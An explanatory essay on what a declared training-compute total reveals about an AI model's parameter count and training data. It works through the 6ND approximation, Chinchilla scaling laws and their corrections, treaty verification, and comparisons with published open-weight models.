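# What a declared training compute total reveals about an AI model's size and its developer's plans

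## What a compute declaration is and who reads it

In a compute declaration, a developer tells a regulator, or a body that checks compliance with an agreement, how much computation it used or will use to train an AI model, and when. The amount is a single figure, the total number of arithmetic steps in the training run. For the largest models, this figure has 26 digits or more.

The EU AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report at 10^26 operations, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Researchers who design ways to verify compliance with possible AI treaties expect that companies and states would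 also have to make such declarations, to each other or to an inspectorate.

Developers of the largest models mostly don't disclose the models' size or how much data they were trained on. Total training compute depends on both, so anyone who obtains the total can try to work them out.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculations called its architecture. During a training run, thousands of chips feed the model text divided into tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. The chips compare the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, then adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens processed, D, which counts a text twice if the run goes through it twice.

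A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as the multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps over the whole run, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. No real run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30 to 50 per cent for large distributed runs. At 40 per cent, the A100 would perform about 7.5×10^19 FLOP in a week.

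Multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation gives a training total without any knowledge of the model. For ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, the published figure was "roughly 2500 V100-days" of chip time. Epoch AI combined this with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent to get 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

The other way is to count the operations that the model itself requires. For the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an approximation that the field has relied on ever since:

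C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and the 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token in each training step. Two of these happen in the forward pass, where the model turns the text so far into a prediction. Each parameter multiplies one input, and the chip adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass then calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed a little. *CWM* (2025), a technical paper on a code-writing language model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute because the chips must calculate that rate of change once for each layer's parameters and once for the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculation for the layer before. The backward pass therefore adds four operations, for a total of six.

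DeepMind's Chinchilla model offers an easy check, because its developers published both quantities. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and 6 × (70×10^9) × (1.4×10^12) is about 5.9×10^23 FLOP. The developers intended Chinchilla to have the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and this result is within about 2 per cent of the original figure for Gopher, 5.76×10^23 FLOP.

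This makes the formula look somewhat more accurate than it is. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which 6ND gives 5.0×10^23. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted Gopher's operations more carefully, they got 6.3×10^23, a quarter more. For six smaller models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. An error of 10 or even 25 per cent is tolerable for a reader who starts out knowing neither N nor D.

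Part of any such gap comes from a term the formula leaves out. In a transformer, each token draws on the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention, and the compute this takes per token grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. With the standard proportions that Kaplan and colleagues assume, attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the total, where S is the passage length in tokens and d is the width of the model (the number of values that represent each token). At a width of 8,192, passages of 4,096 tokens add about 4 per cent, while passages of 131,072 tokens would more than double the compute per token. If a run included a great deal of long-passage training, dividing its declared total by 6 would overestimate the product of N and D.

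N in the formula should also count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process any one token. In a dense model, that is all of them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few, so its active parameters are a small part of the total. A hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, takes about as much compute per token as a dense model with 40 billion. The design is not new; Hoffmann and colleagues cited a mixture-of-experts model with 1.7 trillion parameters. The total number of parameters in such a model cannot be calculated from its training compute, because the formula does not include it.

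A declared total also depends on which stages of training the developer counts. The main run, called pre-training, is followed by stages that refine the model's behaviour, and 6ND describes the main run best. Heim and Koessler recommend declaring pre-training compute alone. A recital of the EU AI Act instead describes cumulative training compute, which includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the generation of synthetic data. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, with one large case at about 14 per cent. Readers of a current declaration cannot safely assume either share. There is also no standard method of measurement. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter for regulation when the compute behind leading models grows fourfold each year, but the details matter more to a rival trying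 to work out a model's size.

### Why an agreement would ask for a compute total

A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous would rather test it, but testing has to wait until the model exists. A developer can state the training compute total before a large run begins, because it plans the run around the number of chips it has and how long it can keep them busy. This gives a government time to require, for instance, strong protection against theft while training is still under way. A declaration can also reveal a model that the developer has not announced.

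Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold in that range would not affect start-ups and university laboratories. It is also hard to avoid, at least with a given architecture and training method, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model.

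A declared total is useful for a treaty because it can be compared with a limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how one state could check that another has stayed within an agreed training total. In the approach they call compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors check the record, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Chips are suitable to count because they are bulky enough to find and specialised enough to be worth looking for. Electricity is less suitable because it has so many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little physical space, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

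The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. It correlates with a model's loss (its average prediction error), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but each correlation is rough, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Heim and Koessler concede most of this. They argue that a compute threshold should be used only to select models for a closer look, while tests of the finished model should determine what the developer must do. This seems enough to justify asking for the number, since the better measures are available too late to serve as a first filter, but it doesn't settle how exact the number has to be.

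*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, finds that no existing rule comes with an independent technical means of confirming that reported compute is accurate or that a developer has reported every relevant run. The survey covers the American order as well as rules still in force. At present, the recipient of a declaration largely has to take the developer's word for the figure, as would a rival who obtained it.

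### Four readers, and how the figure reaches them

The intended reader of a compute declaration is the verifier, the body that receives and checks it. Baker and colleagues allow for either a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has examples of both, since the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states. Of all readers, the verifier has the least need to calculate a model's size from the total, because it wants to know whether the total is above or below a limit. If it needs more information, it can ask for chip records or send inspectors.

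Other governments use the same figure to gauge national capability and whether a competitor is keeping to the rules. A rival developer can use it commercially. The number of active parameters affects what a model will cost to run and therefore its price, the quantity of data gives some indication of how the developer is spending its budget, and a date may give warning of a launch. The fourth reader is the public, which includes journalists, investors and academic researchers. Some of them are very good at this sort of estimation and publish their results, so rivals soon have those too.

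Publishing a declaration gives the figure to every possible reader at once, and some regimes might intend that. Baker and colleagues, for example, list a hypothetical rule under which developers would publicly disclose every frontier model and its training compute. Lawful sharing spreads the figure more slowly and to fewer readers. A regulator might pass a declaration to other agencies or to a partner government, or a treaty might entitle every party to see what the others have filed. Each new recipient adds people and computer systems that have to be secure, and a single failure among them could let an intruder or an employee expose the figure.

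In the remaining route, a state receives the figure legitimately and passes it to its own companies. This route deserves to be taken seriously where two states verify each other, because the verifier is then the rival government, which may have strong reasons to help the developers on its territory. Baker and colleagues define a leak as any unauthorised access, public or not, apart from narrow access for checking compliance. By that definition, a state that briefs a domestic laboratory has leaked the declaration even if nothing is published. The developer would find this hard to detect, since a competitor that quietly moves up its own launch leaves little evidence of why. States negotiating arms control have long insisted that inspections must not expose military secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. With frontier AI, it is not obvious that the two can be separated.

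Baker and colleagues want technology to protect the contents of declarations about chip use, but the declarations they have in mind include the model's parameters, data and code. A compute total alone contains far less information, and specialists disagree about how sensitive it is. The calculation behind the total can reveal more. If a developer reached the total by counting operations, the calculation includes the model's parameter count (N) and the amount of training data (D), so a verifier who asks to see it learns both figures, which a rival would have to infer.

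Without a declaration, the public learns very little about a model's training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, gave the compute of the final training run. DeepSeek disclosed the run's duration and hardware, which provide part of the information needed for the chip-based estimate. AI21 Labs published a total of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but no longer did so a year later. The companies whose models probably used the most compute were the least forthcoming. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies may regard compute as a core competitive advantage and deliberately withhold the information.

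Outsiders fill the gap with estimates of varying quality. Epoch AI grades its own estimates, and the best grade means a 90 per cent chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. For the most speculative estimates, such as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, the factor is 31. An exact declaration would give a single figure for the product of N and D, but not the value of either. Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same training compute, yet Gopher had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the tokens, so nobody could tell from the total alone which of them a developer had built.

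## From a compute total to parameters and tokens

To separate N from D, a rival needs a second relation between them. The usual approach is to assume that the developer chose the compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest training loss for a given amount of compute. The split can be expressed as the ratio of tokens to parameters, r = D/N, which is about 1 for Gopher and 20 for Chinchilla. Experiments put the compute-optimal ratio at roughly 20, and a rival can use that value to convert any compute total into a model size and an amount of data.

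### The best split of a fixed budget

The calculation starts from a formula for a model's loss that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in the Chinchilla study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the error that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by training on too few tokens. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to their losses. Both exponents are around a third, so returns diminish quickly. With α at 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the second term.

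On a fixed budget, a developer that wants more parameters has to give up tokens, because C = 6ND means that D = C/(6N). Substituting this for D leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss therefore follows a U-shaped curve with one lowest point, where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

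αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls for a small percentage increase in N, and the right side measures the same for D. A 1 per cent increase in either costs 1 per cent more compute, so when the two sides are equal the developer cannot gain by moving compute from one to the other. Combining this condition with D = C/(6N) gives the compute-optimal size and data:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

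D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

Here G is a constant, (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents on C/6 add up to 1, as they must if N times D is to equal C/6 at every budget. Dividing D by N gives the ratio:

r = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent in this last formula is zero and r is the same at every budget. N and D then both grow as the square root of C, so a hundred times the compute can train a model ten times larger on ten times as many tokens. The best current estimates are 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. With these, N grows as C^0.51, and r falls by about 6 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. r is therefore close enough to constant over the range of budgets that interests a rival.

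### The working formulas

With r treated as a constant, the rival no longer needs A, B or the exponents. Putting D = rN into C = 6ND gives C = 6rN², and so

N = √(C/(6r))

D = √(C×r/6)

Suppose a developer declares 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the former American reporting rule. At r = 20 tokens per parameter, C/(6r) is 8.3×10^23. The square root of that is the parameter count, about 910 billion, and multiplying it by 20 gives about 18 trillion training tokens. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios and adds the loss the formula predicts with the best current constants.

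| Tokens per parameter (r) | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 1.882 |
| 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 |
| 40 | 645 billion | 26 trillion | 1.881 |
| 400 | 204 billion | 82 trillion | 1.890 |

The predicted loss hardly changes over the first three rows, although the largest of these models has three times as many parameters as the smallest. Even at r = 400 it is only about 0.6 per cent higher. This difference matters more than it seems to, because most of the loss is the irreducible part, E, and a compute-optimal run could reach the same loss, 1.890, with about 4×10^25 FLOP. Still, a developer can depart a long way from the optimum with little increase in loss. This makes a rival's estimate less reliable, because it assumes that the developer stayed close to the optimum.

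### How errors carry through

Taking logarithms of the formula for N shows how far a mistake in either input spreads:

log N = ½ × (log C − log r − log 6)

The error in log N is half the error in log C minus half the error in log r. It is largest when the two errors have opposite signs, and is then half the sum of their sizes. If r is correct, a total that is 30 per cent too high makes N about 14 per cent too high, since √1.3 is about 1.14. For D, half the error in log r is added instead of subtracted. A rival who has the right total but overestimates r will therefore think the model is smaller than it is and its training data larger, by the same factor.

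Taking the square root reduces the effect of errors in C and r on the estimate of N, but r is usually much less certain than C. If a rival's figure for C could be off by a factor of 1.3 and its guess at r by a factor of 4, its estimate of N could be off by a factor of up to √(1.3×4), or about 2.3. Learning the exact value of C would only reduce that factor to 2. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the developer chose to use its compute, and a more exact total cannot remove it.

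### Where the ratio of 20 comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes, each for four different lengths of run, and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, trained models of various sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to each U-shaped loss curve to find its lowest point. These two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for the growth of N with compute. Third, they fitted the loss formula to the final losses, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

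The three methods give similar exponents, but their predictions diverge at large budgets. For a model with a trillion parameters, compute-optimal training takes 1.27×10^26 FLOP and 21 trillion tokens according to the first method. The second method gives 1.59×10^26 FLOP and 26.5 trillion tokens. The third gives 5.65×10^26 FLOP and 94 trillion tokens, more than four times as much data as the first.

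The three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla at the upper end of that range. It answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence for a ratio of exactly 20 tokens per parameter, because nobody trained a 40-billion-parameter model on the same compute to see whether it would do even better.

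The methods disagreed mostly because of a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the third method in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published graph. After setting aside five runs with very little data per parameter, they found that the constants in the 2022 paper fitted the other 240 badly.

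There were two causes. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias the predictions. The fitting program also stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Members of the original team confirmed this second problem, which also explained why their reported margin of error was so narrow. Justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20, compared with about 70 from the faulty fit, and agrees with the other two methods.

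Anyone who copies the constants from the 2022 paper will therefore get a poor estimate. At 10^26 FLOP, the original constants give a compute-optimal model of about 330 billion parameters, while the corrected ones give about a trillion. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) still print the original constants in their graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, but they advise students to treat 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb based on actual runs, not as a result of the formula. This is sound advice for a rival, and the working formulas above follow it.

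The correction moved the central estimate but left a wide range around it. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. In the table above, that range corresponds to models with between 645 billion and 2 trillion parameters. So even if a rival is certain that the developer aimed for the compute-optimal split, the largest plausible size is still about three times the smallest.

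Much of this uncertainty comes from extrapolation. A budget of 10^26 FLOP is about 170 times Chinchilla's and more than 30,000 times the largest budget Hoffmann and colleagues used in their second method. They noticed that the best model size grew a little more slowly at the largest budgets they tested than a simple power law predicts. If this slowdown continues, the best models at today's budgets are smaller than the formula suggests, and the best r is higher.

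### How well the ratio has held up

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in the 2022 paper. The parameter counts it lists for 50 models all differ from those that a standard formula gives for the models' listed dimensions, by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of the standard four, reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with each of the three sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

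Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the parameter counts on purpose to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor raised or lowered r but kept it level across compute budgets. Random errors mostly widened the margin of uncertainty. The damaging distortions affected small and large models differently. For example, adding the same number of parameters to every model raised α and made the best ratio climb with compute. A rival could easily miss such an error among small models, and it would grow as they extrapolated towards 10^26 FLOP.

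An error of this sort helps explain why the field once believed in a very different split between parameters and tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data, which would cut r to a third with each tenfold increase. They had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a larger share of a small model than of a big one. According to later work that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, this omission accounts for much of the discrepancy. Hoffmann and colleagues point to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters, which developers normally reduce over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they would have with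 a suitable schedule. In a direct comparison at 10^21 FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, beat one of 4.7 billion, close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommend.

The robustness study reanalyses the 2022 experiments using Besiroglu and colleagues' code. It shows that errors in the parameter counts are unlikely to have produced the ratio of 20, but it cannot show that a developer with other data and methods would find the same ratio. The evidence on that question is more mixed. Google's researchers, in their work on PaLM 2, also found that N and D should grow at about the same rate. DeepSeek's researchers did too, but they found that the best ratio was lower when the training text was of higher quality, and a rival seldom knows how good a developer's data is.

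The second of the three methods, fitting parabolas, has also drawn criticism. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Czech and colleagues, who showed that the method gives a biased optimum even when the data contain no noise, partly because the true curve is not symmetrical. They estimated that the bias would cost about $1.4 million of compute for a run the size of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, which is a small sum for a project of that scale.

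### When the developer has to repeat text

The derivation so far treats every token as new to the model. But good text is limited, and a developer may train on the same collection several times. Each full pass is called an epoch. D includes repeats, so the 18 trillion tokens that a rival infers from 10^26 FLOP could be 18 trillion different tokens or a collection of 4.6 trillion used four times.

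Whether repetition also changes the best model size is a separate matter. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out. A model of 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. To describe the declining value of repeats, they replaced D in the loss formula with an effective number of tokens:

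effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth between 10 and 11, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that a developer short of data should train a somewhat smaller model for more epochs than the Chinchilla rule implies.

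*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that beyond a certain budget additional compute should go to a larger model trained for fewer epochs. In the 2023 formula, a repeat can become worthless but never harmful, whereas a real model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse on new text. Lovelace and colleagues therefore kept the original loss formula and added a penalty. In its simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a constant, so the harm grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data.

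Lovelace and colleagues tested the advice by training the models that each formula recommended for 500 million different tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula called for 700 million parameters and ten epochs (r of about 7), while theirs called for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs (r of about 0.7). The larger model had a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), at 17.7 against 20.4. They attribute the conflict with the 2023 study to Muennighoff and colleagues' use of basic constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments instead of the 2023 runs. When Lovelace and colleagues re-estimated those constants from the 2023 runs, the two analyses agreed.

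This seems convincing for small models, and it adds another unknown for a rival, because a compute declaration would not mention weight decay. Weight decay is a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it tenfold cut the penalty constant by about 70 per cent. With 250 million different tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the best size under their formula is 3 billion parameters at the ordinary setting and 1 billion at the stronger one.

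These findings may not apply at 10^26 FLOP. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models of at most a billion parameters and 16 epochs, and say they cannot confirm that it holds for the largest models. A developer with 5 trillion different tokens could reach 18 trillion in fewer than four passes, which according to the 2023 results is nearly as good as training on new text. For that developer, r = 20 would still be a reasonable guess. The guess becomes doubtful if the developer has far less text or a training total many times larger.

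The price of data matters as well as the amount. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss formula that counts distinct tokens and total tokens separately, and uses it to divide a single budget between data and compute. When data is free, the best division is the Chinchilla split. As data becomes more expensive, the developer does better with a smaller dataset and more passes over it. The formula predicted held-out results better than five alternatives in 16 of 18 tests, which included several published sets of language-model runs. However, a rival would need to know what a competitor pays for data to apply the formula to that competitor.

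### What a rival has to assume about the developer

The estimate also assumes that the declared total covers one run of one dense model. If part of the compute went elsewhere, the rival will overestimate N. For example, if 30 per cent of a cumulative total went on fine-tuning and synthetic data, a rival who applies the formula to the whole figure will overestimate N by about 20 per cent. If the total covered two models of equal size, the estimate for each would be about 40 per cent too high. To estimate the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, a rival would need a value of r suited to such models, but Hoffmann and colleagues derived theirs from dense ones.

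For the estimate to be right, the developer must also have known and believed the rule that the rival uses. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the right size for Chinchilla because its developers were following their own result. The same ratio gives 69 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, a quarter of the true number, because developers at the time expected more from larger models than from more data. A rival who relies on published research could make a similar error today if the developer has better, private scaling experiments.

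The most doubtful assumption is that the developer wanted the lowest possible loss from its training budget and ignored the cost of running the model afterwards. In the 10^26 FLOP example, the model with 204 billion parameters would need less than a quarter as much compute per token as the one with 910 billion. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on much more text, even if the loss is slightly higher. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

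## How the estimate fares on models whose size is known

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, and many also report how many tokens they trained on. For these models, anyone can estimate the size from the compute total alone and compare it with the actual size. Epoch AI's table of language models lists the parameters, tokens and training compute of models released up to July 2025.

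### Four models with almost the same compute

Four models in the table took between 3.4×10^24 and 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Falcon-180B, a dense model from the United Arab Emirates, has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a mixture of experts, has 52 billion active parameters and trained on 7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture of experts, has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, has about 32 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens.

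With r = 20, the formula gives between 168 and 178 billion parameters for all four. This is almost exactly right for Falcon-180B but more than five times too large for Qwen2.5-32B. The formula underestimates Qwen2.5-32B's training data by the same factor, giving 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion. The table below adds two of Meta's dense models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Its last column repeats the estimate with r = 250, which is closer to recent practice.

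| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | True active parameters | Estimate at r = 20 | Estimate at r = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 3.8×10^24 | 19 | 180 billion | 178 billion | 50 billion |
| Hunyuan-Large | 3.5×10^24 | 135 | 52 billion | 171 billion | 48 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4×10^24 | 400 | 37 billion | 168 billion | 48 billion |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5×10^24 | 554 | 32 billion | 171 billion | 48 billion |
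| Llama 3 70B | 7.9×10^24 | 214 | 70 billion | 257 billion | 73 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 39 | 405 billion | 563 billion | 159 billion |

Most of the error comes from r. DeepSeek-V3's true ratio is 400, so assuming 20 makes the size estimate too large by a factor of √(400/20), or about 4.5. That accounts for almost the whole gap between 168 billion and 37 billion.

Hunyuan-Large's training compute, C, is also uncertain. The 6ND formula gives 2.2×10^24 FLOP from its active parameters and tokens, while Epoch AI lists 3.5×10^24. The wrong tokens-per-parameter ratio alone would make the size estimate 2.6 times too large, and using Epoch AI's total raises that to 3.3 times. Epoch AI's total is also higher for Llama 3 70B, at 7.9×10^24 compared with 6.3×10^24 from 6ND. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same number of parameters and about the same amount of training text, Epoch AI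 lists 6.9×10^24. Even for well-documented models, published totals can differ from 6ND by a quarter or more.

The estimate is too low for some older models, as it was for Gopher. BLOOM and GLM-130B, both from mid-2022, were trained on only two or three tokens per parameter. The formula gives about 55 billion parameters for each, but BLOOM has 176 billion and GLM-130B has 130 billion. A rival therefore cannot correct for the error by always revising the estimate downwards.

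### A ratio taken from recent models

A competent rival who saw figures like these would stop assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's table gives a ratio for ten models from July 2024 to July 2025, and the median is about 240 tokens per active parameter. Using 250, a rounded value, brings the estimates for Hunyuan-Large, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B to within 50 per cent of the true values, and the estimate for Llama 3 70B to within 4 per cent.

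The same change makes the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B 2.5 times too small and the estimate for Falcon-180B 3.6 times too small. Both are very large dense models, and training a model of that size on many tokens per parameter takes a lot of compute. At 250 tokens for each of its 405 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 100 trillion tokens and 2.5×10^26 FLOP, more than six times what Meta used. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, another large dense model from 2024, had a ratio of only 26. A rival who assumes a ratio of 250 is therefore in effect assuming that the developer did not build a very large dense model.

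The improvement is also partly circular, since four of the six models in the comparison are among the ten used to calculate the median. A fair test needs models that were released later.

### Models from 2026

Several open-weight models from 2026 can be used to test the estimate. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a large model, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) covers Flash's successor. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The table includes only the largest of those six. Every model in the table is a mixture of experts.

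| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute as 6ND (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Estimate at r = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8×10^24 | 713 | 68 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 | 673 | 80 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10^24 | 2,460 | 41 billion |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6×10^24 | 248 | 33 billion |
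| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3×10^24 | 2,810 | 54 billion |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 24 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4×10^24 | 721 | 40 billion |

The estimate is right for A.X K2, whose developers used scaling laws to choose its size for a fixed compute budget. It is 60 to 70 per cent too high for GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the largest K2-Horizon model, and more than three times the actual size for the two Flash models. With r = 20, the estimates for these five models would have been 6 to 12 times their actual sizes, so the ratio from 2024 and 2025 is still a much better guess.

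By 2026 many developers had moved to higher ratios. A rival could now switch to 700, which would put the estimates for GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the largest K2-Horizon model within 2 per cent of the models' actual sizes. But that would again fit the ratio to known sizes. The estimate for A.X K2 would also be about 1.7 times too small, and those for the Flash models would still be about double the actual size. The highest ratio in the table is 11 times the lowest, so two models from the same year with the same compute could differ more than threefold in active parameters.

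This comparison makes the formula look more accurate than it would be on a real declaration. The compute column is calculated from the published parameters and tokens, so it leaves out the compute used for attention and for everything after the main run. Attention could add substantially to the total because DeepSeek trained these models on passages of up to a million tokens, although the models reduce that compute by using sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selection of the earlier ones.

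A model's active parameter count is no longer always a single figure. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing an answer. The table uses 16 billion because the model predicts every token during training. With 8 billion, the calculated compute would be half as large and the ratio twice as high.

By this count, all six models also fall below 10^25 FLOP, the EU's notification threshold. Developers rarely publish the sizes of models far above this threshold, so there is little evidence on whether they choose similar ratios for them. The clearest public case is Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Its ratio of 39 is much closer to Chinchilla's than to those of the 2026 models.

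### Why developers train on so much text

Most of the gap for dense models such as Qwen2.5-32B comes from overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it takes less compute to run. With the corrected constants, the loss formula from the previous section predicts a loss of 1.953 for 32.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. It also predicts that a compute-optimal run could reach the same loss with about 110 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, using 1.3×10^24 FLOP instead of 3.5×10^24.

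The smaller model therefore takes an extra 2.2×10^24 FLOP to train. But using a model requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, so the smaller one saves about 1.55×10^11 FLOP on every input or output token. After roughly 14 trillion tokens, this saving equals the extra training compute. A developer that expects more use than this should choose the smaller model, even without counting the benefit of faster answers.

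So r partly reflects how much use the developer expects, which a compute total does not show. Expected use also helps explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a ratio nearly four times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the same developer trained both on almost the same amount of text.

Developers also often train several models on the same text. Four of the K2-Horizon models, with between 3.8 and 32 billion active parameters excluding embeddings, were pre-trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. With later training stages included, their token-to-parameter ratios range from about 740 for the dense 32-billion-parameter model to more than 6,000 for the smallest. No single ratio fits a family like this, because the developer kept D fixed and varied N.

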